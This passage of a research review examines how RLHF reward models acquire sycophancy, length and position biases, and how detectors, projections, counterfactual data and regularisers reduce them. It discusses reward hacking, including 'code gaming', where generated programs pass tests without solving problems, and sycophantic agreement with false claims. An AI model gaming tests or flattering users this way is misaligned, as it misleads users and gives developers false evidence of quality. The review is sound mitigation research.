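In these experiments, agreeing with a false claim always meant giving a false answer, so the direction may partly represent whether an answer is true. It could still be useful, since a reward model should penalise false answers anyway. The next step would be to train a middle-layer probe on agreement with true and false claims in the five reward models, then measure both kinds of agreement after the correction.

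### Whether a different fix means a different cause

Removing a direction works for length bias and fails for sycophancy, but the two could still share a cause, because the result also depends on how each feature relates to correctness. Suppose a reward model learns from the same hurried raters to add one point for length and one point for agreement. On school maths problems, length is unrelated to correctness, so a developer can remove the length bonus without causing errors. Agreeing with the user is sometimes correct, so removing the agreement bonus also causes errors.

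The removal method can work on any bias that lies mostly along one direction, so the fact that length bias and option-order bias both respond to it in several models doesn't show a shared cause either.

Removing the option-order directions cut DeBERTa's spread on GSM8K from 27.7 to 4.3 points but left Skywork-Llama-8B's unchanged. The bias may have a different cause in each model, or a few directions may just capture it better in one model than in the other. For sycophancy, the effect of removal may depend as much on the researcher's choice of labels and layer as on the model.

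Knowing how a bias responds to removal still helps a developer choose a remedy. For length bias, removing a direction is worth trying first because it is quick and reduces accuracy only slightly. For sycophancy, the developer needs examples that distinguish agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong, and a test that reports results for both.

A researcher could test whether the biases overlap inside a reward model by removing the direction for one bias and measuring the other two. Fein and colleagues report how removing each direction affects the corresponding bias and general accuracy, but not how it affects the other biases. If removing the length direction also reduced sycophancy, the model would be using some of the same internal features for both. Researchers would still need to change the training to find out whether the model learned those features from raters,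 from correlations in the data or from its base model.

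## A detector trained on sycophancy and tested on length

Adversarial reward auditing, a method from 2026, comes close to testing whether two biases use the same features inside a reward model. Its developers trained detectors for three ways of getting an undeserved high score: sycophancy, excessive length and code gaming, in which a program passes its tests without solving the problem. They then checked whether a detector for one also caught the others.

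### How the detector works

The researchers trained a policy to find poor responses that a fixed reward model scores highly. Alongside it, they trained a detector network with 25 to 50 million parameters to tell these responses from good ones. The detector takes the reward model's internal activations as input, a vector of 4,096 numbers for each response, rather than the text. It outputs A, its confidence from 0 to 1 that the response is good.

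During reinforcement learning, low confidence reduces the reward:

new reward = R × A^γ

Here R is the original reward and γ sets how severe the reduction is. The researchers set γ to 2 for sycophancy and length, and to 3 for code gaming. In a test on 500 good and 500 poor responses, the detector's average confidence was 0.89 for the good responses and 0.21 for the poor ones. With γ at 2, a response scored 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and a response scored 0.21 keeps 4%.

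The reward model itself scored the two groups almost the same, with an average of 0.91 for the good responses and 0.89 for the poor ones. Its activations therefore contain information about quality that barely affects its score.

### How well detection carries over

The researchers measured detection by AUC, which here is the chance that the detector assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen good response than to a randomly chosen poor one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

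Detectors tested on the same task they were trained on scored 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for code gaming. The sycophancy and length detectors still scored between 0.75 and 0.77 when tested on each other's task. Transfer to or from code gaming was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62.

These figures are best compared only with each other, because the detectors' accuracy depends heavily on the test set. Among high-scoring responses, the length detector's two error rates were 4.4% and 6.8%. Error rates that low imply an AUC of at least 0.89, so the AUC of 0.79 must come from a different, harder set of responses.

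### How much of the mitigation is specific to the pair

The researchers also used each detector to adjust rewards on all three tasks. The first row below shows ordinary reinforcement learning with no detector.

| Detector trained on | Sycophancy | Average length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 tokens | 51.6% |
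| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 tokens | 19.6% |

Transfer between sycophancy and length at first appears almost complete. The sycophancy detector shortened responses 91% as much as the length detector, and the length detector reduced sycophancy 89% as much as the sycophancy detector.

But the code detector also helped on both tasks, although neither involves code. Its effect is an estimate of how much any detector would help, and subtracting it leaves the improvement that may be specific to sycophancy and length.

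| Transfer | Total reduction | Reduction by the code detector | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy detector, tested on length | 169 tokens | 101 tokens | 68 tokens (40%) |
| Length detector, tested on sycophancy | 30.3 points | 17.6 points | 12.7 points (42%) |

By this estimate, about 60% of the transfer is generic. The code detector could barely tell good responses from poor ones on the other two tasks, so it probably worked by weakening the training overall. If it gave every response a confidence of 0.7, for example, then with γ at 2 every reward would roughly halve. The penalty for drifting from the reference model would stay the same, so the effect would match doubling β. The policy would stay closer to its starting model, which was sycophantic only 36.2% of the time.

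Another experiment in the study supports this explanation. When the researchers chose the detector's examples of poor responses at random, its average AUC was only 0.58, yet it still reduced average length to 238 tokens and sycophancy to 49.2%. With this detector as the control, the specific part falls to 36% of the transfer for length and 23% for sycophancy. This control may be too strict, though, because the detector was trained on data from the task it was tested on.

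The code-gaming results suggest that a larger share of the transfer is specific to sycophancy and length. On code gaming, the sycophancy detector achieved only 31% of the code detector's reduction, and the length detector 23%. If those percentages measure how much each detector helps on an unrelated task, then about 66% of the transfer to length and 74% of the transfer to sycophancy is specific to the pair. The estimate therefore ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending on the control. The first estimate, about 40%, may be too low if the code detector kept its harsher γ of 3 on the other tasks.

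Shorter responses also don't necessarily mean less length bias, because the policy may have dropped useful detail rather than padding. A proper test would compare padded and concise versions of the same answer, as Fein and colleagues did.

### What the two detectors may have in common

Sycophancy and length bias may share a mechanism in the reward model that each detector picks up. This would explain the transfer results, but not the behaviour of the policies that searched for poor responses. The policy trained to exploit length became only slightly more sycophantic, rising from 36.2% to 41.8%, while the one trained on code gaming reached 58.7%. If length bias and sycophancy shared a mechanism that code gaming did not, exploiting length should have raised sycophancy more than code gaming did. This is only indirect evidence, because it shows what a policy generalises from its training, which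 may differ from what the reward model rewards.

The two biases also developed differently during ordinary training. On the length task, true performance peaked early and then fell while the reward kept rising. On the sycophancy task, reward and true performance rose together for a long time before they diverged. One mechanism could still produce both patterns, since the tasks differ in other ways.

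The detectors may instead transfer because sycophancy and length both appear in ordinary prose. The researchers report that code gaming forms a separate cluster in the reward model's activations. For a detector trained on prose, activations from the other prose task would then resemble the training data more than those from code would, even if the two prose biases had unrelated causes. Testing this would require a third prose bias, such as a preference for bullet points or a confident tone. If the sycophancy detector worked equally well on that bias, its success with length would be weak evidence of a special link between length and sycophancy.

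A detector could also learn to recognise unusual text that scores highly, whatever the reason. The researchers chose most of their training examples partly by a general criterion for suspicious high-scoring responses. A detector trained with that criterion alone reached an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for the full method.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) finds something similar in a different reward model. Responses that exploit that model are unusually far from normal responses in the model's internal space, after accounting for how much normal responses vary in each direction. A developer can measure that distance without knowing which bias is involved.

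The weak transfer to code is only partial evidence against the idea that the detector responds to unusual text, since what is unusual in prose may be normal in code. Some signs of exploitation do seem to transfer between the two. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) identified directions linked to cheating on coding tasks and used them to change a language model's activations. Using the same directions also reduced cheating on 309 prose tasks, with new thresholds chosen on 91 other prose tasks. The experiment studied models that write responses, so it doesn't show that reward models contain the same directions.

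Finally, the poor responses on the sycophancy task may simply have been long. The detector would then have learned about length directly, without any common mechanism. Sycophantic responses are not always longer (Lamparth and colleagues found shorter endorsing responses on Reddit), but a policy trained to maximise reward may write differently. Repeating the transfer test with good and poor sycophancy-task responses of equal length would settle this.

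The transfer could also come from similar data or from a detector that responds to unusual text in general, and both explanations seem at least as plausible as a shared mechanism. The transfer is useful to developers whichever explanation is right. A single detector trained on all three tasks reduced sycophancy to 39.2%, average length to 165 tokens and code gaming to 21.4%, almost as low as three separate detectors did.

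The researchers did not test position bias, so these results can't show whether it shares a cause with sycophancy and length bias. The same method could test option-order bias by collecting wrong answers that score highly only because their option is listed first, then checking whether the sycophancy and length detectors assign them low confidence.

### Nineteen scores that rise together

Another way to look for a common cause is to examine a reward model that scores different qualities separately. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such model, ArmoRM, which gives 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty and verbosity. Each score comes from its own head, a small linear layer, and all the heads read the same internal vector. Another network then weights the scores according to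 the prompt and adds them up.

Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so a weighted sum would have favoured long answers. To prevent this, the developers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

adjusted score = r_i − λ_i × r_verbose

They chose each λ_i so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

An analysis posted on an online forum measured how strongly the original scores correlated on 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF. Of the 171 pairs of heads, 25 had a rank correlation above 0.7, and the average was 0.45. The correlation was 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, and 0.77 between complexity and verbosity.

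The heads explain only part of this. Their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the overlap between them accounts for 28% of the variation in the correlations. Most of the rest probably comes from the internal vector that all the heads take as input. The forum analysis attributes this to pretraining, where safe and helpful text often occur together. However, Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM on a reward model that had already been trained on preference data, and they kept that part fixed while fitting the heads. The correlations could therefore come from preference training instead.

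Two heads that agree could also both be accurate, since a correct answer is usually more helpful. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between ratings of helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer, one of the human-rated datasets used to train ArmoRM.

In HelpSteer, where one person rated each response, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26. It fell to 0.06 in HelpSteer2, where at least three people rated each response and the developers discarded about half of all ratings. More careful rating may have weakened the link, but HelpSteer2's responses also came from stronger models and were three times as long, so the drop can't be attributed to the raters alone.

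The forum analysis separated the qualities by selecting pairs from HelpSteer2 in which one rating differed by at least two points and the others by at most one. The verbosity head picked the more verbose response in 95% of the pairs that differed in verbosity. In the pairs that differed in helpfulness, the helpfulness head picked the more helpful response 67% of the time and the safety head did so 71% of the time. With about 200 pairs, the difference between those two heads could easily be chance. ArmoRM can recognise verbosity quite precisely, even though its scores for other qualities tend to rise with it.

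Some of the analysis's labels are doubtful, because it refers to heads for engagement, relevance and depth, which are not among the 19 that Wang, Xiong and colleagues list. Wrong labels would not change the number of strong correlations, but they could make claims about particular heads wrong. The labels for the five qualities that HelpSteer2 also rates are less doubtful, since they appear in the published list.

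ArmoRM has no head for sycophancy, so the correlations among its scores can't show whether sycophancy rises with length. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, comes closer to testing this by estimating directions for agreement and verbosity inside ArmoRM and an earlier Skywork reward model. In the Skywork model, both directions partly align with the one that raises the score, with cosine similarities of 0.34 and 0.32. This is weak evidence of a common source, because the directions for confidence (0.26) and hedging (0.25) also partly align with it, although the two traits are near opposites. The method may be picking up something that all these examples share. In ArmoRM, no similarity is larger than 0.08.

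The directions also fail to match the Skywork model's behaviour. When Nadaf compared its scores for actual responses, the model gave lower scores to both longer and more sycophantic ones, though the test used only three pairs for length and two for sycophancy. A more direct approach would be to add a sycophancy head to ArmoRM. This would take little compute, because the other heads are linear regressions on saved activations and were fitted on an ordinary processor. Using examples of agreement with both correct and mistaken users, a researcher could then check whether the sycophancy and verbosity scores still rise together among responses of equal length.

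## What comes from the base model and what from later training

The correlations among ArmoRM's scores could come from pretraining or from later training. One way to separate the two is to compare a base model with the assistant built from it. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for five families of language models. They studied whether seven biases triggered by misleading cues in the prompt first appear during alignment tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and whether these biases share a direction inside the model.

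### Finding a direction for giving way to a cue

Each test pairs a plain multiple-choice question with a version that adds a cue pointing to a wrong option. In "suggested answer", the cue closest to sycophancy, the user says they think the wrong option is right. In "post hoc", the prompt contains a fake earlier reply in which the assistant chose the wrong option. The other cues are an irrelevant fact, an irrelevant argument, worked examples with wrong answers, and two kinds of worked example with a misleading pattern.

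A model gives way on a question if it answers correctly without the cue but picks the cue's option with it, and resists if it answers correctly both times. Gupta and colleagues dropped all other questions. They then built a difference-of-means direction, as Fein and colleagues did, from the model's activations in every layer at the last token of the prompt. They subtracted the average activation when the model resisted from the average when it gave way. Every prompt used for this contains the cue, so the direction represents whether the model followed the cue, not whether the cue was present.

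For six of the biases, the researchers had questions from four datasets. They built each direction from three of the datasets and used it to predict which questions in the fourth would elicit the bias. The mean AUC ranged from 0.69 in Mistral to 0.82 in Qwen. The signal was strongest between 55% and 74% of the way through the network, which is another reason to look for sycophancy in a reward model's middle layers.

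To check that the direction affects answers, the researchers subtracted a multiple of it from the activations in every layer. They chose the multiple for each model so that at least 90% of the answers that had resisted the cue stayed correct. This corrected 7.4% of the errors in Llama and 20.1% in Qwen, with the other families in between. Subtracting a random direction corrected less than 5%.

The net benefit is smaller than it appears from those figures. Qwen followed the cue to a wrong answer about 3,700 times and answered correctly despite it about 11,900 times. Correcting 20.1% of the errors therefore fixes roughly 740 answers, while losing 5.2% of the correct answers breaks about 620. The same estimate for Gemma is 760 fixed and 260 broken. The correction also made 2% to 6% of correct answers wrong on prompts that contained no cue.

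### Base models that rarely gave way

The table shows how often each base model and its tuned version gave way. The percentages are shares of the usable questions, calculated from the published counts.

| Model family | Base model gave way | Tuned model gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 times (0.3%) | 5,953 times (46.9%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 times (1.6%) | 5,222 times (31.7%) |
| Mistral-7B | 95 times (6.6%) | 5,626 times (49.8%) |
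| OLMo-2-7B | 280 times (7.6%) | 7,146 times (64.7%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 times (54.4%) | 3,677 times (23.6%) |

Gupta and colleagues report that four of the five base models gave way 0.2% to 4% as often as the tuned models, but this compares raw counts, and the base models had far fewer usable questions. As a percentage of usable questions, these four gave way about 1% to 13% as often as the tuned models, which is still a large difference.

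Qwen is the exception, because its base model yielded more than its tuned version did. Qwen's developers had used earlier assistant models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. The base model may have learned assistant-like behavior that way, but the comparison can't test this.

OLMo-2's developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training, so we can see when the change happened. Supervised fine-tuning, which came before any preference training, raised the rate of giving way from 5.3% to 57.7%. (The 5.3% is lower than the table's figure, apparently because it also counts questions on which the model switched to a third option.) The directions had also mostly formed by the end of fine-tuning. Their average cosine similarity with the final directions was 0.83, and they predicted giving way about as well as in the final model (AUCs of 0.755 and 0.759). In this one family,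 preference training cannot be the main source of cue-following.

A base model might represent a cue without acting on it. To check, the researchers gave each base model the questions on which its tuned version had followed the cue or resisted it, and tried to tell the two groups apart from the base model's activations. They repeated the test without the cues, because some questions are harder than others. For models other than Qwen, adding the cue raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.09.

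The paper describes the signal in the tuned models, 0.20 to 0.31 above chance, as three to five times stronger than in the base models. The true ratio is probably smaller, because only the base models' figure subtracts what can be detected from the questions without a cue.

The result for suggested answers also differs from the average. Adding this cue raised the base models' AUC from 0.54 to 0.70, while the average gain for five of the other cues was just 0.03. The tuned models reached 0.83 with the cue, so the base models' AUC was already about 60% as far above chance as theirs. Pretraining may therefore contribute more to sycophancy than to the other biases in the study.

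### Separate directions with overlapping effects

In Qwen, four biases had very similar directions: suggested answer, irrelevant fact, wrong examples and one of the misleading patterns. Every pair had a cosine similarity between 0.72 and 0.85. The researchers picked these four because they clustered in Qwen, so the other families are the real test of whether they cluster. The cluster was weaker in Gemma and Mistral, and absent in OLMo and Llama. In Llama, only one of the six pairs had a similarity above 0.10. Whether two biases share a direction therefore depends on the model as well as the biases.

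Biases that look alike in behaviour can also have different directions. The suggested answer and post hoc biases both lead a model to stick to an answer it has already seen, but the cosine similarity of their directions ranged from −0.25 in Llama to 0.40 in Gemma. These directions are clearly different, though not always unrelated, since two random directions in a space with this many dimensions would have a similarity close to zero.

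The researchers then used one bias's direction to correct another bias:

| Direction subtracted | Errors corrected in Llama | Errors corrected in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The bias's own | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Another bias's | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Random | 0.8% | 4.4% |

Using another bias's direction worked about 74% as well as using the bias's own direction in Llama and 63% as well in Qwen, after the effect of a random direction was subtracted. The Llama result is surprising because directions for different biases in that model are nearly perpendicular on average. Llama also needed a correction five times as strong as the main one, which must have made it lose more than 10% of its correct answers.

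If the directions for length bias and sycophancy in a reward model turned out to be perpendicular, a developer might conclude that each bias needs its own correction. The Llama result shows that one correction could still reduce both, so the developer would have to test how correcting either bias affects the other.

### Why another comparison reached a different answer

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that counting changed answers mixes two things: how far a suggestion moves a model, and how firmly the model held its answer. They measure these separately:

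lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the suggestion's push is at least as large as the original answer's lead over it. If a base model has a lead of 1 and a suggestion pushes it by 1.5, it changes its answer. A tuned model with a lead of 4 and a push of 3 keeps its answer, even though the suggestion moved it twice as far.

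The tests covered 13 checkpoints from five lineages, including four of the families that Gupta and colleagues used. Later training made the models' leads about two to twenty times larger. Every base model already gave more weight to some sources than to others, such as a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, the same suggestion had more effect on both the base and tuned models in 196 of 200 cases.

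When the prompt contained a user's suggestion, the base models changed their answers more often than the tuned models did. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite. The prompt format may explain part of the conflict. In their experiment, the Llama base model had only a quarter as many usable questions as the tuned model, yet Yao and colleagues found the two almost equally accurate on exam questions (64% and 67%). The base models may have handled the prompts badly. For instance, a model that always gave the same letter would count as resisting the suggestion whenever that letter was correct.

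Some apparent deference may also be a response to the mere mention of an option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B, moved models at least half as far towards B as a professor's statement that B was correct. The same could happen in Fein and colleagues' sycophancy test of reward models. A version of the test that mentions the wrong option without endorsing it would show how much of the measured sycophancy is a response to the user's opinion.

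Yao and colleagues agree that later training matters when the user objects after the model has answered. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every tuned model gave them up more often than its base model did. In Tülu 3, another openly documented model, giving up answers was most common after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it. In OLMo-2, it increased at every stage.

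The boundary between pretraining and later training is also unclear, because pretraining can include instruction data. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested moral judgements in 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. They supplied the model's first verdict, then measured how much a user's disagreement raised the chance that the model would change it. In OLMo-3 7B, this effect grew from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, just after the developers added instruction data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning.

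Instruction data is therefore a plausible source, whichever training stage it enters, and it would fit the Qwen exception. It can't be the whole explanation, because Apertus also had some instruction-style text in its pretraining data.

Huang and Cai found that later training more clearly affects which questions a model gives in to pressure on. They first predicted this for Tülu-3 8B from its behaviour without pressure. Adding the checkpoint after preference training as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. Two models with the same average sycophancy can therefore fail on different questions, so a developer who switches models should not reuse a list of known failures.

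### When preference training does add sycophancy

Preference training can still increase sycophancy a great deal. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged OLMo-3-7B's correct answers to exam questions. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

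The preference data contained no clear examples of sycophancy. Only 4% of it came from conversations with more than one turn, and in the few where the user corrected a fact, the preferred response did not wrongly give in. But in about half the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the preferred response and a small one had written the rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one.

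Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the labels. Training on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35% when the large model's responses were preferred, but only 0.6% when the small model's were, well below the rate before training. Across 15 versions of the experiment with different pairs of writers, the ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the result.

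The developers chose the preferred responses by which model wrote them, so no rater took a shortcut. A scalar reward model trained on the same pairs might learn to reward sycophancy by favouring the large model's style, though nobody in this study tested that. If the large model also wrote longer answers, the reward model could learn length bias from the same pairs, and both biases would come from how the developers built the data.

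The effect of preference training depends on the data and the test. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy fell slightly after preference training in the official Tülu 3 checkpoints. Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 with free-form questions and a series of increasingly forceful objections, and found that DPO raised its rate of abandoning correct answers by only 3.3 points. The rate was already 60.5% before DPO, which left less room for an increase.

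Yang and colleagues also measured how far training examples extended along a direction for sycophancy. Preferred responses extended further than rejected ones in all three model families they studied. But supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the average values were similar in two of the families, so the models had far more exposure to sycophancy before preference training began.

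### What reward models inherit

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examines reward models directly, whereas the studies above all examine models that write answers. It had ten leading reward models, each built on either Llama or Gemma, score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It used a published word list from psychology that separates agency (words such as "freedom" and "success") from communion ("love" and "friendship").

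Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The same contrast appeared in the word probabilities of the instruction-tuned models and of the pretrained models they were built on, so it existed before any reward model training.

They then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same preference data and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed steady. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the final gap, and removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs.

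A reward model built on Qwen preferred communion even more strongly than the one built on Gemma, and it still differed from both of the others after 100,000 training pairs. Another developer's reward models still differed strongly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

These results do not conflict with those of Gupta and colleagues. The researchers built their own reward models from instruction-tuned models, not directly from pretrained ones. A reward model built this way could inherit both values from pretraining and cue-following from supervised fine-tuning. In that case, sycophancy would be present before training on preference labels began, even if the pretrained model had very little.

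Inheritance from the base model could also affect length bias. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model or its relatives, even after accounting for the preference data. If one family of models tends to write longer answers, reward models built on it might favour length as a side effect. The study of values did not measure length bias, sycophancy or position bias, so these possible effects of inheritance remain untested.

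### Running the comparison on reward models

The results of Gupta and colleagues do not carry over directly to reward models. A policy can give in to a user even if a reward model built from it would score the correct answer higher. Gupta and colleagues also used single-letter answers, which cannot show length bias, and left out their benchmark's position-bias test because it requires a model to act as a judge.

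In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky used a design that researchers could adapt. They trained two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 human-like errors of judgement, such as being swayed by irrelevant numbers. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of error than models with the same instruction data.

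A researcher could train a reward model from each of the pretrained, fine-tuned and preference-trained checkpoints of at least two model families, using the same preference data, then repeat this with a second preference dataset and several seeds. They would measure length bias with padded solutions, sycophancy with wrong suggestions from users, and position bias with reordered options.

| What changes the bias most | Likely main source |
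|---|---|
| The family of the pretrained model | Pretraining or architecture |
| Starting from a fine-tuned instead of a pretrained checkpoint | Instruction data |
| The preference dataset | Labels, or correlations in the preference data |

Changing the base model of the Skywork reward models moved length bias and sycophancy in opposite directions, whereas a shared source would make all three biases rise or fall together.

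The amount of preference data would also need to vary, because a bias that looks inherited after 13,000 pairs might disappear after 100,000. If sycophancy depended mainly on the starting checkpoint, a developer could reduce it by building the reward model from an earlier checkpoint, but would then need to check how much accuracy the model lost.

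## Planting and removing misleading cues in training data

Researchers can test which feature of the preference data produces a bias by keeping the base model fixed and editing the data, either to plant a misleading cue or to remove an existing one. This is a more direct test than comparing checkpoints, which can show when a bias appears but not what in the data caused it.

### A planted phrase

*Beyond Reward Hacking* plants the phrase "Yes, you are right" at the start of 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. In each prompt, a user asks a question, suggests the correct answer and says they are not sure. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the preferred responses and some ordinary Anthropic dialogues, then used the response pairs to train a reward model and a policy.

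With an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 92.67% of test prompts. Something like this is expected under the Bradley-Terry model. If exactly one response in each pair has the phrase and the reward model has no other basis for distinguishing them, the phrase adds ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, to the reward. The drift penalty was weak, with β starting at 0.01, so even a tenth of that bonus would make the ideal policy about a million times more likely to give an answer with the phrase than one without it, if the two began equally likely.

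The researchers measured only the policy, so their figures don't show how strongly the reward model itself favoured the phrase. The policy had also already learned the phrase from fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

### A penalty for depending on the cue

Ideally, a response would get the same score with or without the phrase. Training for this directly would require both versions of every response. The paper instead penalises the reward model when its scores for responses with the phrase and its scores for responses without it have different distributions. It measures the difference by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which searches a family of functions for the one whose average differs most between two groups. The training loss becomes

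loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × Σ MMD(scores in group m, scores in group m′)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the sum covers every pair of groups. The phrase gives two groups, with and without. For length, the researchers sort responses into 10 to 30 bins.

The "unconditional" version of the penalty compares all responses at once. The "conditional" version compares preferred responses only with other preferred responses, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones. The share of prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase fell to 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

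A simple case shows why the conditional version should work better. Suppose a perfect reward model gives every preferred response 1 point and every rejected response 0. Because the phrase usually opens the better answer, responses with it average 0.8 and responses without it average 0.2. The unconditional penalty lowers the model's performance on the training objective because of this gap, even though the phrase has no effect on the scores. The conditional penalty is zero, because there is no gap among the preferred responses or among the rejected ones.

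The reduction from 92.67% to 19.78% is hard to interpret because a prompt counts only if all 50 of its answers contain the phrase. If every answer were equally likely to contain it, these figures would correspond to per-answer rates of 99.8% and 96.8%. The rate probably varies between prompts, so the true reduction may be much larger. The paper also describes the check as whether any of the 50 answers contained the phrase, and under that definition the penalty worked very well.

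In the length test, the researchers trained 60 policies with the penalty and 56 with an ordinary reward model, and most of the 56 had an explicit deduction for length. The policies trained with the penalty achieved better combinations of win rate and length. Raising λ also made the reward model rank shorter responses higher. The researchers did not compare padded and concise versions of the same answer, so some of the change could reflect a weaker preference for useful detail.

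### What a planted cue can and cannot show

The experiment shows that a correlation in the data is enough to make a policy repeat an agreeable phrase, but not that ordinary reward models became sycophantic this way. They could have learned sycophancy from a natural correlation in the preference data or inherited it from a fine-tuned base model.

The planted correlation is also much stronger than natural ones. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response wins about 59% of the pairs that differ in agreement, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.36, roughly a quarter of the planted one. The user's suggestion is always correct, so the data never rewards endorsing an error. The policy learned to voice agreement, but the test doesn't show whether it would also accept a false claim.

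To show that a correlation caused a bias, researchers have to remove the correlation from ordinary data and see whether the bias shrinks. Singhal and colleagues did this by balancing length, and it worked on two of three datasets.

### Rewriting one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* studies cues that were already in the data. It examines how four reward models trained on an early Skywork dataset respond to length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each cue, a language model rewrote 100 responses to have more of it, then rewrote those rewrites to have less. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the originals, so that any general effect of rewriting would affect both. Three people also judged each pair.

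The reward models favored the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people favored it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. On sycophancy, the reward models favored the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did, but three general-purpose language models acting as judges favored it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

These tests do not isolate the features perfectly. The paper's example of a longer rewrite also adds information, such as exercising for at least 30 minutes a day. The sycophantic rewrites validate the user's perspective and mirror their language, so they test an agreeable tone more than the endorsement of a false claim.

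To see where the preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response used list formatting, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The reward models favoured list formatting about as much as people did, despite its larger skew in the data. They chose jargon far more often than people did, although its skew was equivalent to a bonus of only 0.18 points. The size of a skew was therefore a poor guide to how far the reward models would depart from human judgement.

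The paper suggests that reward models amplify small skews. Alternatively, the base models may already have favoured jargon. All four reward models were trained on the same dataset, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

### What counterfactual examples change

The researchers then tried to remove the biases by adding new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, rewrote the rejected response to include it, and kept the original label. A reward model fine-tuned on these pairs should learn that the feature does not make a response better. The table shows how the reward models changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

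| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The preference for length fell, but the change was barely statistically significant. The change in sycophancy could be due to chance, and the reward models' disagreement with people may even have grown. There was less excess sycophancy to remove, since the models already favoured agreeable responses less than people did. There were also only 500 new examples for sycophancy, compared with 1,000 for length.

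In the new pairs, the added feature appears only in rejected responses, so the reward model can learn that the feature is always bad. This does little harm when the feature is padding, but when it is agreement, it could lead to the trade-off that Fein and colleagues found, in which reducing sycophancy also reduces agreement with users who are right.

The researchers also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 examples of each. The preference for the longer version fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, almost as large a drop as with 1,000 length examples alone. 500 length examples may have been enough, or the jargon and vagueness examples may also have reduced length bias. Training on jargon and vagueness alone and then measuring length bias would distinguish these explanations. The joint training left out sycophancy, so it can't show whether reducing length bias also affects sycophancy.

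### Shuffling responses between prompts

All of these methods require a developer to name the cue in advance. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, try to avoid this by assuming that real quality depends on the prompt, while misleading cues can be recognised from the responses alone. They take the responses to one prompt, mix in responses to two other prompts chosen at random, and label the new pairs by three rules:

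- If both responses answer the prompt, the original label stays.
- If only one answers the prompt, it wins.
- If neither answers the prompt, the pair is a tie.

A long answer about garlic that won under its own prompt now loses to a short answer about exercise when the question is about exercise, so length should become less useful for predicting the winner. The same should apply to any other property a response has regardless of the prompt, including properties nobody has thought to check. Singhal and colleagues had tried a smaller version of this idea.

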